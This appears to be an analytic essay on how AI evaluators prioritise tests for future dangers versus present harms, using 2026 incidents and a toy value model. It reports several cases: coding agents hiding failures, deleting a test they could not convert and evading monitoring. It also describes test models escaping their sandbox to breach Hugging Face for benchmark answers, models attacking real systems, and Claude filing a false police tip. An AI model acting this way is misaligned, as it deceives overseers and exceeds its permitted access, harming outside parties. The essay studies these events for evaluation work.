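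This argument counts against some dangerous-capability tests as well as social-impact evaluations. METR included its own past work among the efforts that had focused on the period before release, but still thought such tests were necessary. The argument is a bigger problem for social-impact evaluations because most of them need users.

### Five expected risks

People who try to foresee risks deserve attention only if they are reasonably good at it. For each risk, the table gives a year by which somebody had named it and a year by which evaluators could test for it, though earlier dates are defensible for several of the risks.

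| Expected risk | Named by | Tests by | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 2023 | 2024 | No publicly known mass-casualty attack with AI's help |
| Cyber offence | 2023 | 2024 | Models under test broke into real companies' systems |
| Deception | 2021 | 2023 | Coding agents sometimes hid failures from their users |
| Large-scale persuasion | 2019 | 2024 | No clear case of AI persuasion deciding an election |
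| Automated AI research | 1965 | 2024 | METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed |

Cyber offence is the clearest success, since evaluators had hacking tests about two years before the break-ins. Evaluators also developed tests for automated research, but more slowly. METR published RE-Bench 59 years after Good's warning.

Deception has appeared in a milder form than many people feared. Coding agents have hidden unfinished work, which is very different from the patient plotting that Cotra warned about in 2021. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. Agents evaded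 monitoring in a similar share of sessions. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

Evaluators could count cases of "deception" only after they had defined it as specific behaviors they could look for. Anthropic describes this as finding "concrete anchor points" for abstract threat models. Its examples include an agent that alters records or hides a code change.

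Biological weapons are the hardest risk to assess. Developers now restrict their strongest models from helping people make such weapons, and no publicly known attack has followed. As with the Y2K software repairs, the precautions may have worked or the danger may have been exaggerated. Models that anyone can download offer a rough comparison because users can remove their safeguards, but they are usually less capable than the best models.

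Persuasion is the feared capability that looks most like a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading news. OpenAI released it that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People expected propagandists to use chatbots to sway voters, but the better documented harm came from private conversations in which nobody had told the chatbot to persuade anyone. Evaluators had identified roughly the right capability but largely missed how it would harm people, and they also missed an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

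We can't calculate a success rate from these five rows, because they include only risks that became prominent. Anyone who names enough dangers will be right about some of them. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, criticize existing tests for a "foresight deficit" and propose 94 categories of risk, from leaks of private data to the misalignment of superintelligent AI. If uncertainty about the future is enough to justify a test, there is no obvious limit to the number of categories.

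If a threat model describes the steps to a harm and what the early ones would look like, evaluators can check for those early steps first and stop if they never appear. That justifies a brief first check for many dangers and extensive tests for only a few. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for benchmarks had a similar rule.

Tong and colleagues also found evidence for the complaint. Nearly all the models they tested did well on long-established risks such as hate speech, and much worse on newer ones such as risky autonomous behavior. They attribute this gap to developers having had longer to train models against the older risks. That is plausible, but the newer tests may simply be harder, and scores for hate speech and autonomy are not really comparable.

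### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can turn security flaws into working attacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had left off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to know the most the models could do. The models escaped their closed-off environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

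Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The models also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI's published framework covered this danger with a threshold for cyberattacks, and the models were being tested for that capability. OpenAI was much less prepared for the test itself to cause the harm. Eighteen months earlier, METR had correctly said that a model could do damage before release. But METR had imagined models that sabotaged research or recruited human supporters, whereas these models were trying to get a good score.

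OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion into its systems and began containing it before the two companies' security teams made contact, although OpenAI says its team also noticed the activity. More testing for hacking would not have helped much, because OpenAI already had the evidence and did not act on it.

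Anthropic took even longer to notice its own incidents. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and within a day had identified three cases in which its models had attacked real systems, the earliest in April. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed badly configured test environments, false information given to the models and too little monitoring. One older model kept attacking after identifying the systems as real.

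The breaches complicate the case for earlier and harder tests, because such tests can themselves be dangerous. When Canal worried about the price of unpublished flaws for a harder hacking benchmark, one frontier developer suggested that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder". Axios published Canal's account about a week after the breach became public.

A test can also stop measuring what its designers intended soon after publication. The ExploitGym paper came out on 11 May and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. An evaluator who checked only the final answers could have mistaken stolen solutions for skill at the exercises.

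Early tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved its scores substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. Models that often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between testing and real use.

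Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concludes that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model did better on the tests someone has built. But evaluators can't find a gap between a test and real use until they have the test. OpenAI has begun to track this gap, which it could not have done if it had waited for a perfect test.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic informed them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records,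 marked as spam.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out two days later. It describes other cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Сизов reported in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) that Anthropic found the cases in a review that began in July. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

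Anthropic's published risks covered these cases only loosely. In April 2026 Anthropic had described a threat model in which an AI system with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. The October cases involved a similar disregard for limits, but they affected outsiders and led to no disaster. They also don't contradict Anthropic's earlier forecast. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk from models acting on their own at "very low, but not fully negligible", but this referred to actions that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and marking a tip as spam falls far short of that.

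The model in Philadelphia needed little skill to fill in a form. Anthropic describes most of the October behavior as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The models that attacked Hugging Face did much the same with far greater skill, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken or missing tools. A capability test could have shown how much damage such a model might do, but evaluators needed a propensity test to learn whether it would stop at an obstacle.

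### Old weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptography results are the best recent argument for testing early. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the American government, which on 2 December advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

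The usual category of cyber offence only partly covers finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. OpenAI's "critical" threshold, for example, concerns security flaws that engineers can often fix by updating the affected program. A weakness in the mathematics affects every system that uses the method, and engineers have to replace the method. But the companies were already testing for cryptographic skill, and their researchers noticed the problem before any of the models reached the public.

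The case also gives a rough idea of *r*, the time needed to act on a result. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new methods over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small companies will probably take longer. Outsiders can't tell how much time the tests gained, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

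A separate set of results shows why a capability score need not predict harm. On 30 November Anthropic published work by one of its models on lattices, the grids of points on which several of the new post-quantum standards rely. The model had found a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. For a lattice with *k* components of size *n*, its running time grows roughly as

*n*<sup>poly(*k*) · log *n*</sup>,

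where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed, this grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, so the attack gains on older methods as *n* increases. But the two American standards in question keep *n* at 256 and get their extra security by raising *k*.

CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, concludes in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks take far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond what anyone can carry out. A test that recorded only whether a model could find a faster attack would have counted this one as a complete success.

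The result is still useful as a warning. CIRG expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support. It also wants AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into each attempt. Such reports would make a capability score much more informative about harm, since a failed attack means little if the model spent only ten minutes on it.

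### Did present harms take up the evaluators' time?

Another part of the complaint is that evaluators miss emerging capabilities *because* they are busy with present harms. The 2026 cases offer almost no support for this. OpenAI was testing for hacking when its models attacked Hugging Face, and both companies were testing for cryptographic skill. The failures were in monitoring, securing the test environments and deciding when to stop. No published account suggests that work on bias or emotional dependence had taken people away from those jobs.

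The zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* don't support the causal claim either, because the survey left out agent tests. The claim is more plausible outside the large companies. A university group that runs cheap question sets on bias may have no money left for tests that take an agent many hours. But such a group usually can't get access to an unreleased model, so dropping its bias tests would not let it find a dangerous capability before release.

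The British government's institute publicly ruled out work on bias in 2025, which is the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question. But it had apparently been doing little of that work anyway, so the change can't have freed much time for testing dangerous capabilities.

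## How can evaluators choose tests when they disagree about the future?

Evaluators who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can sometimes still agree on what to test this year. They need to try because forecasts of AGI range from the late 2020s to 2050. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the fundamental challenge as deep uncertainty about AI's overall course while its present effects grow.

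### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator can afford one more test and has to choose between a future danger and a present harm. All the numbers here are invented. The value of testing for the future danger is

*V* = *p* × *q* × *L*,

where

- *p* is the chance that the danger arrives before anyone could build a test in response to it;
- *q* is the chance that the test result changes a decision, for example by delaying a release;
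- *L* is the loss that the new decision averts, in any unit that the evaluator also uses for the present harm.

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *L* is 1,000, and the present-harm test is worth 15 after allowing for the chance that the developer ignores its result. The future-danger test is then worth 200 × *p*, which equals 15 when *p* is 0.075. Anyone who puts *p* above 7.5% should test for the future danger. Two people who put it at 10% and 40% should therefore choose the same test, even though they disagree a lot about the future.

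The break-even value of *p* is 0.015 ÷ *q*, so it depends heavily on whether anyone will act on the result.

| Chance that the result changes a decision (*q*) | Break-even chance of the danger (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 30% |
| 0.01 | None: even a certain danger gives a value of only 10 |

Doubling *q* raises a test's value as much as doubling *p*, though people argue far more about *p*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that an evaluation's value ultimately depends on whether its findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards. Even when a test works, *q* can be well below 1. OpenAI's staff let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert, and the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users after testers said it felt off. An evaluator who is unsure about *p* may do more good by getting a developer to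 say in advance how it will respond to a bad result.

Evaluators can also give *p* as a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains how an evaluator might put the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, instead of claiming to know it is 40%. If *p* is between 5% and 10%, the future-danger test in the example is worth between 10 and 20. The present-harm test is worth 15, so the estimate doesn't show which test is worth more.

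### A budget for four tests

The choice gets easier when evaluators can run several tests, because a second test for the same danger usually adds less than the first. Suppose each further test of the same kind is worth half as much as the one before, so that four present-harm tests are worth 15, 7.5, 3.75 and 1.875. The first future-danger test is worth 40 to an evaluator who thinks *p* is 20% and 2 to one who thinks it is 1%, so both value it more than the fourth present-harm test.

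| Four tests | Total value if *p* = 20% | Total value if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 present | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 3 present, 1 future | 66.3 | 28.3 |
| 2 present, 2 future | 82.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 present, 3 future | 85.0 | 18.5 |
| 4 future | 75.0 | 3.8 |

The first evaluator would choose three future-danger tests and the second would choose one. If they compromise on two tests of each kind, each evaluator loses less than 3 points by their own estimate, even though their estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 20.

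Returns probably do diminish in practice, so another benchmark of the most common kind is unlikely to add much. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behavior. This finding doesn't support either complaint about testing over the other, since a known risk can be a present harm or a future danger.

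The argument for a mixture of tests applies better to the whole field than to each team. A half-finished test of automated research may be useless, so small teams can specialise while funders make sure the field as a whole runs a mixture of tests.

A mixture also can't reconcile people whose estimates are very far apart. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. These are not estimates of *p*, but someone who thought *p* was 0.12% would value the first future-danger test at 0.24. For that person, two tests of each kind would be worth nearly a fifth less than four present-harm tests. If *L* were 8,000 instead of 1,000, however, they would have reason to include one future-danger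 test.

### Who decides how bad a harm is?

Anyone who can choose *L* can therefore make almost any test look worthwhile. Few evaluators explain how they judge severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

Money is the obvious common unit for comparing risks. In an illustrative calculation, Yu and colleagues combined a benchmark's failure rate with estimates of how often the problem comes up in use and how much each case costs, and arrived at a liability of around $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. Such a figure would help the company, but it doesn't measure users' losses, and many people who are harmed never sue. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that the insurance industry's methods, which suit harms with a clear price, can miss risks that come from several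 problems interacting.

The calculation also ignores who bears the harm. It counts small losses spread across a million comfortable people the same as ruinous losses to a few poor people, if the totals match. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that evaluators might start with high-risk uses such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with systems that affect the most vulnerable people. Evaluators can follow this advice without a forecast, but it works better for choosing among social-impact evaluations than for deciding how many dangerous-capability tests to run, because an unreleased model has no users to rank by vulnerability.

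Some harms may have no common measure. Even fairness is hard to reduce to a single number, because statisticians have shown that, under reasonable assumptions, a scoring system cannot meet several common standards of fairness at once. For example, if two groups reoffend at different rates, a useful but imperfect risk score generally cannot indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Comparing unfairness with a different kind of harm, such as an epidemic, is even harder.

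Funders could avoid part of the problem by reserving a share of the budget for each broad kind of harm and comparing tests only within each share. They would still have to argue about the shares, but at least openly. People who live with a harm should have a say, and when groups disagree about how to rate it, Yu and colleagues would treat the disagreement as information instead of averaging the ratings.

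### Criteria for a worthwhile test

OpenAI uses a checklist instead of multiplying estimates. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger gets a threshold only if it meets all five of the company's conditions. Extreme severity therefore can't make up for failing another condition, whereas a very large *L* can make up for a small *p* in the invented example.

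A checklist keeps people from justifying a test by imagining an ever larger disaster. However, OpenAI's checklist requires a danger to be new, which excludes most present harms. It also requires the danger to be measurable, though OpenAI softens this by keeping a separate list of poorly understood risks to research. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI also planned a workstream to find "unknown unknowns" alongside deep testing of the dangers it already tracked.

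Evaluators can also choose tests whose results would change the minds of people who disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But neither group changed its beliefs much during the study, and the researchers expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, out of roughly 20.

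Careful selection still seems to help. For *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk. The average question with an answer in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Only eight superforecasters supplied the estimates behind this comparison. They estimated how much the answers would change their minds about human extinction, not what any company would do, so an informative test can still have a low *q*.

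The design of a test also affects whom it persuades. Sceptics have less reason to distrust a simple test, because its designers have fewer chances to steer the result. A graded score, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, stays informative for years, whereas a pass mark is mostly useful when models are close to it.

### One benchmark for every risk

Evaluators could also put present harms and future dangers into the same benchmark. Tong and colleagues did this when they tested 22 models across 94 categories of risk.

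Testing for a broad range of risks revealed at least one problem that an evaluator testing only for catastrophic dangers would have missed. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of a Chinese model tuned for long reasoning, gave unsafe answers to 19% of the questions about use in industry and public services, compared with less than 1% for the ordinary version.

The existential-risk part is weaker evidence because it tests only written answers, and a model can give an alarming answer about copying itself without being able to do it. This part gives a model written scenarios about seven dangers, including self-copying and loss of human control, and another AI model, GPT-4o, judges the answers. On average, 12% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 63% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were judged unsafe. Tong and colleagues plan more realistic simulations.

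The average also weights the seven dangers equally, which amounts to choosing a value of *L* for each one without anyone having to defend the choice. A broad benchmark is therefore best used as a low-effort first check to help evaluators decide where to look harder.

### Correcting tests after release

Weidinger and colleagues propose comparing test results from before release with what happens afterwards, and revising the tests when the two don't match. In their example, users misapply code that works, so evaluators would add a test of whether people can understand the code. Similarly, American regulators issued new guidance on who should take part in medical device trials after reports of device failures that affected racial groups unequally.

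Car safety developed in the same way, but its tests improved because so many people had already died. The industry first blamed drivers, and the response was driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, attention turned to seat belts and car design, and European rules later took account of pedestrians and cyclists. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance also came after users had been harmed.

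Evaluators can't rely on this approach alone for a catastrophe that might happen only once. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared. It recommends methods from fields such as nuclear safety and aviation, including scenario analysis and the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. These methods can clarify where experts disagree but may not resolve the disagreement. Some experts consider loss of control implausible within several years, others consider it likely, and others think it deserves attention mainly because it would be so severe.

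The *Singapore Consensus* includes both present effects and future capabilities in its research priorities but doesn't rank them. This is understandable because more than a hundred people had to accept the document, but it gives little help to an evaluator who can run only a few tests.

Its more practical suggestion is to run field tests in stages, as drug companies do, starting with small controlled trials and widening them gradually. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, so they can find out whether a model helps people plan a biological attack without waiting for an attack. The results still depend on the participants and the task, but these studies are closer to real use than exam questions are.

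### Keeping room for unlikely ideas

Any fixed rule for choosing tests has another drawback. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when one rule dominates a field, ideas that score badly under it may disappear before anyone discovers what they are good for. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear.

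AI has its own examples. In the late 1990s, a rival method outperformed neural networks on benchmarks, and most researchers adopted it. Nearly all advanced AI is now based on neural networks. The mathematics behind their training appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, which didn't mention neural networks. Safety research has a smaller example in sycophancy tests, which began with fears about future systems.

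Lotfi and colleagues want reviewers to use several scoring systems and accept the best work under each. They also suggest choosing partly at random among proposals of similar quality, and protecting exploratory work for a limited time. A funder of AI tests could rank proposals once by *p* × *q* × *L* and again by how much evaluators might learn from a new method, then pay for the top few on each list.

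All of Lotfi and colleagues' examples are ideas that survived. They admit that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost, and compare their case to protecting species before anyone knows which will prove essential. The comparison is reasonable, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend. They also say that if they are wrong, the only harm is "some inefficiency". That is too optimistic for an evaluator with three days of access to an unreleased model, because an experiment that finds nothing might take the place of a test that would have found a serious fault. Exploratory work belongs mainly in long-term research, where delay does less harm.

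Their warning about law is more persuasive. Researchers can drop a poor benchmark within months, but a government may take years to change a legal standard based on it. Regulators who require particular tests should therefore set a date to review them.

### Preparing without a forecast

Anticipatory governance is an approach to new technology that prepares for several futures instead of predicting one. Daniel Barben, Erik Fisher, Cynthia Selin and David Guston set it out for nanotechnology in 2008, combining foresight about plausible futures with public discussion and closer collaboration between social scientists and laboratories. An AI evaluator might imagine one future in which agents run most software companies by 2030 and another in which people use chatbots much as they do now. A test of whether a model stops when it meets a restriction would be useful in both.

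Nordmann, who had earlier criticised ethicists for treating speculative breakthroughs as certain, thought even this required too much knowledge. Nordmann's *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* argues that people can prepare for the future without knowing what it will be like. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station, and pilots practise engine failure in a thunderstorm. They are preparing for accidents in the world as they know it, because versions of those accidents have happened before.

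Nordmann contrasts this with anticipating a world that new technology has transformed. People in that world will have different values, so we can't judge their technology for them, and we can't know how their society will have developed. We can still imagine a different world and ask whether we want it, as long as we don't treat it as a forecast. Trying too hard to see the future can also distract people from the present. Nordmann's example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

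Guston had defended speculation against similar criticism, warning that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help perpetuate present injustices. The two agreed that people should be free to choose their future, but disagreed about whether people who imagine possible futures are exercising that freedom or surrendering to whatever technology brings.

Nordmann's distinction rules out fewer AI tests than it first appears to. If a plane hitting a reactor counts as a familiar kind of accident, then so does a model copying itself across the internet, because computer worms have done that since the 1980s. Capability tests also measure what a model can do now. But somebody had to imagine a self-copying model before METR could test for one, so evaluators need at least some of the foresight that Guston defended.

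Nordmann's argument is stronger on how to respond. Institutions that adapt quickly are useful whichever forecast is right, and they also change which tests are worth running. Suppose evaluators keep some staff free and agree on access to models in advance, so that they can build a new test in weeks instead of months. If this cuts *p* from 10% to 5% in the invented example, the value of building the future-danger test today falls from 20 to 10. The present-harm test then becomes the better choice, even though nobody's forecast of AI has changed.
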